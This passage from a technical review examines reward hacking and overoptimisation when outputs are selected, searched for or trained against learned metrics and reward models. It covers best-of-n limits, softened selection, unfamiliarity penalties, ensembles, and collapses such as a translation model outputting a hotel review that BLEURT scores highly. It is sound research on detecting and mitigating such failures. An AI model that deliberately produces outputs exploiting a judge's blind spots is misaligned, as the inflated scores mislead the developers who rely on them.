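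- As in Mroueh's result, a KL divergence of K limits the gain in average quality to σ × √(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of quality.
- M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. If a fraction p of these are suitable for a new prompt, choosing the best of them raises quality by at most σ × √(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The smaller of the two limits applies. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further selection can't raise the limit, because the reward model provides no more information to select on.

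The second part assumes that the quality of one answer gives no information about the quality of any other. Real reward models are useful because they generalise from the answers in their training data to similar ones. The limit therefore doesn't strictly apply to them, and the experiments are better evidence.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used them to choose from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score across all pool sizes.

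For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, but log M itself explained 99.0%, which was not significantly different. The square root of log M fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies. When noise changed about a third of the labels, log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. The exact formula is therefore uncertain, but the returns clearly diminish. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in M explained only 57% of the variation, and the square root of M explained 80%.

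If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, increasing the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 would raise the gain by about 40%. Making large pools safe by collecting more preferences of the same kind would therefore take a great many more of them.

### When true quality rises, peaks or falls

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) formally defines overoptimisation, or reward hacking, for methods that select outputs without retraining the generator. These methods have a setting that controls the strength of selection, such as the number of candidates. Raising it increases both the average proxy score and the KL divergence. Reward hacking occurs if, beyond some threshold, the average true reward falls while the other two keep rising.

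What happens depends on how true reward changes along the proxy's ranking. Khalaf and colleagues replace each proxy score with its percentile among the generator's answers, from 0 to 1. They then distinguish four cases by the direction of true reward at the two ends of the ranking:

| True reward near the bottom of the ranking | True reward near the top of the ranking | Effect of stronger selection on average true reward |
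|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises throughout |
| Rises | Falls | Rises, then falls |
| Falls | Rises | Falls, then rises |
| Falls | Falls | Falls throughout |

One of their examples can be worked out exactly. True reward is proportional to u¹² × (1 − u), scaled to a maximum of 1, where u is an answer's percentile by the proxy. It rises until the 92nd percentile, then falls to zero at the top. A single random answer has an average true reward of 0.19. The best of 12 or 13 by the proxy averages 0.68, the best of 100 averages 0.27, and the best of 1,000 averages 0.03. The proxy ranks most answers correctly, but with 1,000 candidates the winner nearly always comes from the small region where its ranking is wrong.

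Average true reward can have more than one turning point, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one for any bounded true reward. Suppose that answers are good (1) between the 50th and 99th percentiles of the proxy's ranking and above the 99.99th, and bad (0) everywhere else. Average true reward then rises from 0.49 for one answer to 0.93 for the highest-ranked of 6, falls to 0.06 for the highest-ranked of 500, and rises again to 0.63 for the highest-ranked of 10,000. Their proof mistakenly applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with the strength of selection. The statement does hold if true reward changes direction at most once along the proxy's ranking, as in the example with u¹².

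The condition at the bottom of the ranking also matters less than the table suggests, because best-of-n starts from a random answer, not the worst one. Going from one candidate to two changes average true reward by exactly twice the covariance between true reward and proxy percentile. If that covariance is negative, selection lowers average true reward starting with the second candidate, even if the proxy is right about the very worst answers.

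### Softened selection

A developer can reduce the damage by not always taking the top answer. In soft best-of-n, candidate i wins with probability

exp(λ × uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λ × uⱼ),

where the sum runs over all candidates in the pool. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. For example, with λ = 5 and candidates at percentiles 0.50, 0.90 and 0.99, the probabilities are 5%, 37% and 58%.

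Khalaf and colleagues tune λ with HedgeTune, which uses answers with both proxy and true scores to look for the λ at which average true reward stops rising. At that λ, true reward and proxy percentile have zero covariance, on average, among the answers the rule would choose from each pool. HedgeTune can also tune the number of candidates in ordinary best-of-n.

They first tested it on 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, using a proxy they had altered to rank the best summaries in reverse order. When the reversal affected only the top 5%, tuned softening gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about 50 candidates onward. This shows that the method works when the proxy has the kind of fault it was designed for.

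In a second test, Khalaf and colleagues used proxies with ordinary training errors. They trained small reward models, with 44 million parameters, on 10,000 to 80,000 preferences from a gold model, and in some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They then used the proxies to choose among 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. As the pool grew, the true reward rose and then fell in some runs, while in others it fell from the start, or stayed flat and rose only with very large pools. The rise and fall was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less training data.

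Where true reward had a peak, softened selection did about as well as best-of-n with the best number of candidates. Its true reward then stayed nearly flat as the pool grew, so its advantage is that too large a pool does little harm.

Both versions need true scores for a sample of answers. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a stronger judge or a reward model that is too expensive for everyday use. A developer who has these scores can also use them to find the best pool size, and selecting from a smaller pool takes less computation than softened selection from a larger one. Softening makes more sense when the pool size is fixed for other reasons.

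### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, change the scores and keep the usual rule of taking the highest. They start from the idea that a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it has seen, and subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity:

1. Collect ordinary answers from the generator, without any labels.
2. Train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of these answers.
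3. For a new candidate, measure how far the prediction is from the actual representation. A large error suggests an unusual answer.
4. Subtract a multiple of this error from the reward and deliver the candidate with the highest result.

Yu and colleagues call their method caution. Robotics and game researchers had used the same kind of error for the opposite purpose, to reward a learning system for exploring unfamiliar situations.

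They tested it on problems with checkable answers, not on open chat questions. Llama-3.2-3B wrote up to 512 answers to each problem. The problems came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (a mixture of reasoning tasks). They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best pool size and with all 512 candidates.

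| Chosen by | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best | MATH-500, 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best | BIG-Bench Hard, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

The reward model did badly with large pools, especially on BIG-Bench Hard, where it chose a correct answer only 1.7% of the time. Adding the penalty reduced the loss of accuracy in every case but did not eliminate it. On GSM8K with 512 candidates, the penalty raised accuracy by 9.6 points, a relative gain of 13%. Yu and colleagues highlight a gain of 15.5%, which compares their method at its best pool size with the reward model at 512 candidates.

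On the two harder sets, choosing by familiarity alone worked better than combining it with the reward model's score, so using the reward model made the choices worse. This result shows more about how bad the reward model was on those tasks than about how well the penalty corrects a reasonably good one.

Part of the improvement also seems to come from formatting. The prompt asked for the final number in a set form at the end. One long solution to a laundry problem halved the wrong person's load and left out the required ending, yet the reward model gave it one of the highest scores among 1,000 answers. The penalty moved it down to 996th. Yu and colleagues note that most answers to easier problems contain the right result but some ignore the format, and that the penalty filters these out. A simple format check might achieve some of the same gain.

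The unfamiliarity measure depends on what the reward model has learned. When Yu and colleagues trained the predictor to reproduce the reward model's own representation, accuracy on GSM8K with 512 candidates reached 81.0%. When they trained it to reproduce a random network instead, accuracy never exceeded 74.9% at any strength of penalty. A more accurate predictor wasn't necessarily better, because it could also reproduce unusual answers well and so fail to flag them.

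Unlike softened selection, caution needs no true scores to train the predictor. It needs typical prompts, answers from the generator and access to the reward model's internals. Developers who rent a judge over the internet usually lack that access. The developer also has to set the strength of the penalty. On GSM8K with 512 candidates, settings of 0.6 and 0.8 gave 80.2% and 81.0%, but 0.2 gave only 72.5%, so a developer without any labelled problems could easily choose a setting that is too weak.

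Yu and colleagues also compared caution with softened selection on GSM8K and found caution more robust. They suspect that methods based on KL divergence add little to best-of-n, which already keeps KL low unless the pool is enormous. However, selection by the reward model still lost nearly 8 points here because it reached answers that the model misjudged, even though KL is at most 5.2 for 512 candidates.

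### Several reward models at once

Reward-model ensembles apply the same idea as the metric ensembles in translation. The developer trains several reward models and chooses the answer with the highest average score or, more cautiously, the one whose lowest score is highest. Suppose three models give one answer scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 0.2, and another answer 1.5, 1.4 and 1.3. A developer using only the first model would choose the first answer. Under either ensemble rule, the developer would choose the second, which has a slightly higher average (1.40 against 1.37) and a much higher lowest score (1.3 against 0.2).

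The method doesn't need true scores or a sample of familiar answers, but if all the models make the same mistake, neither their average score nor their lowest score can reveal it. According to Yu and colleagues, earlier research by Eisenstein and others found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

Ensembles also take a lot of computation to train. Yu and colleagues point out that training a good reward model can take as much computation as training the language model it starts from, and that organisations typically train only one for each purpose. Caution adds one small network to an existing reward model, but it can miss an overrated answer that looks ordinary. An ensemble could still catch that answer if at least one of its members scored it correctly.

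## Search and training against the same score

Best-of-n can only return an output that the generator has already written, so a flaw in the target metric does no harm unless some candidate happens to fit it. Search and training remove that limit. A search procedure edits and recombines the best outputs found so far, and training changes the generator itself, so both can produce outputs that would never have turned up in a pool of candidates. (Filtering training data by a metric had milder effects in Pombal and colleagues' experiments.)

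Search and training also apply the metric repeatedly. A single round of best-of-n can make an output at most n times as probable, but the effects of successive rounds multiply. If each round triples the share of the highest-scoring output, seven rounds can multiply it by more than 2,000.

### Evolving translations towards a metric

Jon and Bojar (2023), in *Breeding Machine Translations*, tried this on 150 Czech sentences, using a genetic algorithm to search for English translations with high scores:

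1. Take 40 translations of a sentence, half from beam search and half sampled, and copy each 50 times to get a population of 2,000.
2. Score every translation with the target metric.
3. Fill each place in the next generation with the best of three translations from the current one.
4. Pair these up, and in one pair out of ten swap the ends of the two sentences at a random point.
5. Occasionally replace, insert or delete a word at random.
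6. Repeat for 300 generations.

The new words came from the 40 original translations, a Czech–English dictionary or a general English word list. The original translations stood in for the reference in metrics that need one, as in MBR decoding.

The table compares this search with plain selection from the same 40 translations. The searches shown used words from the original translations and the dictionary. UniTE is a learned metric from a different team than COMET's, and Jon and Bojar trusted it most among their held-out metrics.

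| Target metric | Method | COMET-QE | COMET | UniTE | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | 0.244 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.707 | 56.6 |
| COMET-QE | Selection | 0.384 | 0.539 | 0.327 | 0.714 | 55.7 |
| COMET-QE | Search | 0.555 | 0.335 | 0.032 | 0.602 | 45.5 |
| COMET | Selection | 0.293 | 0.585 | 0.341 | 0.719 | 57.4 |
| COMET | Search | 0.288 | 0.619 | 0.336 | 0.712 | 56.7 |
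| COMET-QE, COMET and BLEU | Selection | 0.362 | 0.598 | 0.369 | 0.726 | 57.5 |
| COMET-QE, COMET and BLEU | Search | 0.420 | 0.625 | 0.395 | 0.717 | 57.4 |

Selecting outputs by COMET-QE slightly raised their UniTE and BLEURT scores. Searching with COMET-QE raised COMET-QE more than twice as much as selection did, but lowered UniTE almost to zero. When the search could use any word in the English list, UniTE fell to −0.326.

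One of the original translations read "Model was killed by chef." The search changed it to "Model Kiranti Tarkio killed by molluscan stalkier", which no translation system would have put in a candidate pool. The change raised COMET-QE from 0.28 to 0.64 but lowered UniTE from 0.70 to −1.22.

Searching with COMET did much less harm. It gave a higher COMET score than selection did and left the held-out metrics almost unchanged. Searching with lexical metrics was also harmful. When the search could see the real reference, it raised chrF to 87.1, compared with 65.4 for the best selection, but UniTE dropped to −0.08.

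Searching with COMET-QE, COMET and BLEU together prevented the collapse and raised UniTE above the level that selection had reached with the same three metrics, though BLEURT fell slightly. BLEU seems to have been essential, perhaps because it kept the search close to the wording of the original translations. A search with the two COMET metrics alone reached only 0.348 on UniTE. The evidence for a real improvement over selection is thin, since UniTE rose for 43% of sentences and fell for 35%, and there were no human ratings. The method is also far too slow for everyday use, because 150 sentences could take five days on one graphics processor.

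### A hotel review for every sentence

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) found a stranger failure when they trained small translation models on a metric. Their method, minimum risk training, generates 12 translations of each training sentence, scores them against the reference, and adjusts the model to make the high-scoring ones more probable.

Training an English–German model on BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15%, while BLEU fell to zero and COMET went from positive to strongly negative. The model had learned to translate unrelated sentences as a garbled German hotel review praising the location and the staff. Two nearly identical versions of this review accounted for 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations. BLEURT gave the review a score of 0.87 even when the reference was just "123".

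The review came from the training data, which contained many hotel reviews, so the model could already write such text fluently. But it would hardly ever have written one as a translation of an unrelated text, such as a political news report. This is probably why Freitag and colleagues got better human ratings when they selected English–German translations by BLEURT, although they used different models and other versions of the metric.

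Not every metric or language pair led to a collapse. Training on BLEURT for translation into English also raised COMET and UniTE. Training the English–German model on COMET raised UniTE by about 10% and BLEURT by 2%, but lowered BLEU by 15%. BARTScore was the worst target: training on it lowered the other metrics in all six translation directions, and one of the resulting models produced long strings of "Mallorca!"

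Yan and colleagues found two remedies: mixing minimum risk training with ordinary training on reference translations, and training on BLEURT together with either COMET or BERTScore. Both pairs of metrics restored the variety of the outputs to that of the human references, with no repeated sentences. Training on BLEURT and COMET together raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5% each, more than training on COMET alone did. UniTE is only a partly independent check, because it is built on the same language model as COMET.

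### Image models that converge on one picture

Image generators can collapse in a similar way. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the Aesthetic score, using 45 prompts that each named a common animal. They computed how small changes to the generator's weights would alter the finished picture's score, then changed the weights in the direction that raised it. This exposes a metric's weaknesses much more directly than trying random seeds. The pictures improved at first, but eventually they all looked very similar.

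Training on other scores gave more useful results. A model trained on PickScore, which predicts human preferences, also did fairly well on HPSv2, a separate preference model. Clark and colleagues then trained on a weighted mix of PickScore, HPSv2 and the Aesthetic score. This model drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly almost every time, up from less than half the time before, but it sometimes added elaborate detail when the prompt asked for a simple style. The best remedy they found for overtraining was to scale down the learned changes to the weights, which moves the model part of the way back to the original.

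These translation and image models are now old, but researchers still expect the problem. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) disputes Clark and colleagues' view that collapse points to a deficient metric, and argues that maximising the average score causes it. If one picture of a cat scores higher than every other, a generator gets the best average by always drawing that picture, however good the metric is. This explains the loss of variety, but whether the favoured picture is any good still depends on the metric. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) also trains on the Aesthetic score, but checks the results with CLIPScore, ImageReward and a measure of how much the pictures differ. Its comparison with Clark and colleagues' method uses pictures from just before that method collapsed.

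In translation, the failures have become less obvious, as with Shy-hunyuan-MT's inflated automatic ranking in the 2025 contest.

### Gains that held under other judges

Several 2026 studies had more encouraging results: training against one language-model judge also improved the scores from other judges. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on answers scored by GPT-5.4. Most of the reward was for helpful, correct and coherent answers, and the rest was for predicting the judge's marks. They then had judges from two other companies score the answers. The table shows the change in quality from the untrained model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

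| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 (training judge) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | +0.060 | +0.024 | +0.036 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | +0.004 | +0.023 | +0.015 |
| Arena-Hard 2.0 | +0.007 | +0.019 | +0.027 |
| WildBench 2 | +0.007 | +0.023 | +0.016 |

If the model had mainly learned GPT-5.4's quirks, the gains should be largest in the first column. They are only for HelpSteer2, where the gains under the other judges were 40% and 60% as large. Most of the gains are small, about a fifth of a point on the judges' original 0 to 9 scale. Each result also comes from a single training run, and no people rated the answers.

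*QUBRIC* (2026) varied the training judge instead, using a model with 32 billion parameters, one with 235 billion and a leading commercial model, all applying the same written criteria to each answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the three trained models as substantially better than the starting model and about equally good. The result therefore didn't depend much on which judge was used, but a flaw in the shared criteria would have affected all three trained models.

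The gains were larger for practical instructions, such as how to sell a share of a flat. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) trained three models with a judge that compares each set of steps with a reference procedure from the web and checks for any mistake that would prevent success. All three improved by more than 10 points on a separate set of procedures. But the same judge supplied both the reward and the test scores, so the result doesn't show whether other judges would agree. That judge matched human annotators 80.5% of the time. The models also showed no systematic losses on 12 standard benchmarks, which is better evidence that the gains carry over. Chang and colleagues found that neither memorised web pages nor better formatting explained the gains.

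Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite search queries in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. One version's reward depended only on whether the search found passages containing the answer. Another version's reward also included a judge's marks for the query itself, based on criteria from experts. Adding the expert criteria raised the share of questions with an answer in the top three results from 71.9% to about 74%. A separate language model then wrote answers from those results, and two judges not used in training rated them. The answers' average score rose from 0.743 to 0.755 out of 1. The gain is small, but the judges rated the final answer rather than the query, so a query that merely satisfied the expert criteria wouldn't have raised the score.

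The most direct human check is in *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), which trained models to answer factual questions, with Qwen2.5-72B judging whether each answer was correct. People and six judge models from four companies then checked 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. No judge model accepted an answer that the people had rejected. But the samples are small. One contained 44 wrong answers, and accepting none of them is compatible with a judge that would accept up to about 7% of wrong answers.

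### Summaries trained on two imperfect metrics

Earlier successes with combined metrics suggest that two mediocre metrics together may be a better training target than either alone. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson tested this in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2025), using SBERTScore, which compares the meaning of sentences, and SummaC, which uses entailment. They generated pairs of very similar summaries, kept only the pairs on which both metrics preferred the same summary, and trained the model to favour that one. The metrics disagreed on 27% to 37% of pairs.

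They evaluated four models on two datasets with AlignScore and FactCC, which were not used in training. The table gives the XSum results for the smallest model and two newer ones.

| Model | AlignScore, before | AlignScore, after | FactCC, before | FactCC, after | ROUGE-L, before | ROUGE-L, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 86.6 | 65.7 | 83.3 | 36.4 | 33.9 |
| LLaMA-3.2 | 86.1 | 88.7 | 75.1 | 77.4 | 19.2 | 18.3 |
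| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 82.5 | 83.2 | 75.9 | 80.5 | 14.8 | 14.0 |

Both factuality scores rose for every model on both datasets. Training on a single metric was much less reliable and lowered AlignScore in 13 of 32 runs. Training on both metrics never lowered it, even without discarding pairs on which the metrics disagreed. Discarding those pairs helped further in 11 of 16 comparisons.

AlignScore is not fully independent of SummaC, because both use entailment. GPT-4o-mini, which judged overall quality, preferred the summaries from before this training in seven of eight comparisons, choosing them 53% to 61% of the time. In five of those seven, the margin is too large to be chance. GPT-4o-mini's explanations suggest that the trained models left out details to avoid mistakes, much as the factuality-selected summaries in Wan and colleagues' study became less informative.

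### Detailed feedback and a single score

Developers can also optimise a model's prompt without changing its weights. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, did this for an agent that writes reports with citations. After each batch of reports, GPT-5.5 read the agent's work and the judges' comments and proposed a new prompt. The comments covered separate questions, such as whether a link worked and whether the cited page supported the claim.

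The best prompt raised the score by 0.202 on the 24 tasks used to choose it, but by only 0.079 on 500 tasks about new topics. The difference is mostly due to the optimiser's curse, as luck on a small sample had inflated the winning prompt's score. Nearly half of that prompt was memorised answers to training questions, which didn't help even on those questions.

In a further test on 120 new tasks, optimising with separate comments raised the score by 0.075, while giving GPT-5.5 only a single overall number lowered it by 0.021. GPT-5.5 evidently needed the comments to fix what was wrong. The loss is uncertain because each version had only two runs, and one of the single-number runs produced no improvement to accept.

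These figures measure transfer to new tasks, with judges from the same company as the agent. To test transfer to another judge, Lumer and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 score 12 tasks. Its scores showed a larger gain than the original judges' scores on the same tasks (0.129 against 0.069). One author also labelled 48 citations by hand and agreed with each judge 80% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. Both results are encouraging, but the samples are very small.

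### What separates these results from the failures

The amount of training is probably an important difference. The BLEURT model reached its highest score after 5,750 steps, while the COMET model needed only 550. COMET and UniTE also rose early in the BLEURT run, just as Clark and colleagues' pictures improved before they converged. Zhang and colleagues used only 160 different prompts, and Bansal and colleagues penalised the model for moving too far from its starting point. Gains after such limited training don't guarantee that a longer run would be safe.

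Most of the successful studies also scored outputs against something specific, such as a known answer, a reference procedure or a list of separate criteria. This makes it harder for one all-purpose output to score well on every input. But a reference is not enough by itself, since the hotel review still scored highly on BLEURT, which uses one.

Even a large, modern judge can reward poor outputs. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict what would happen next in a simulated household. When a 235-billion-parameter judge supplied the reward, it gave high scores to predictions that showed no real understanding of the situation.

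A single number can also work as a training signal. Zhang and colleagues' model received one number for each answer, and its gains held under other judges. Lumer and colleagues' result applies more narrowly, to an optimiser that has to read the feedback and work out what to change.
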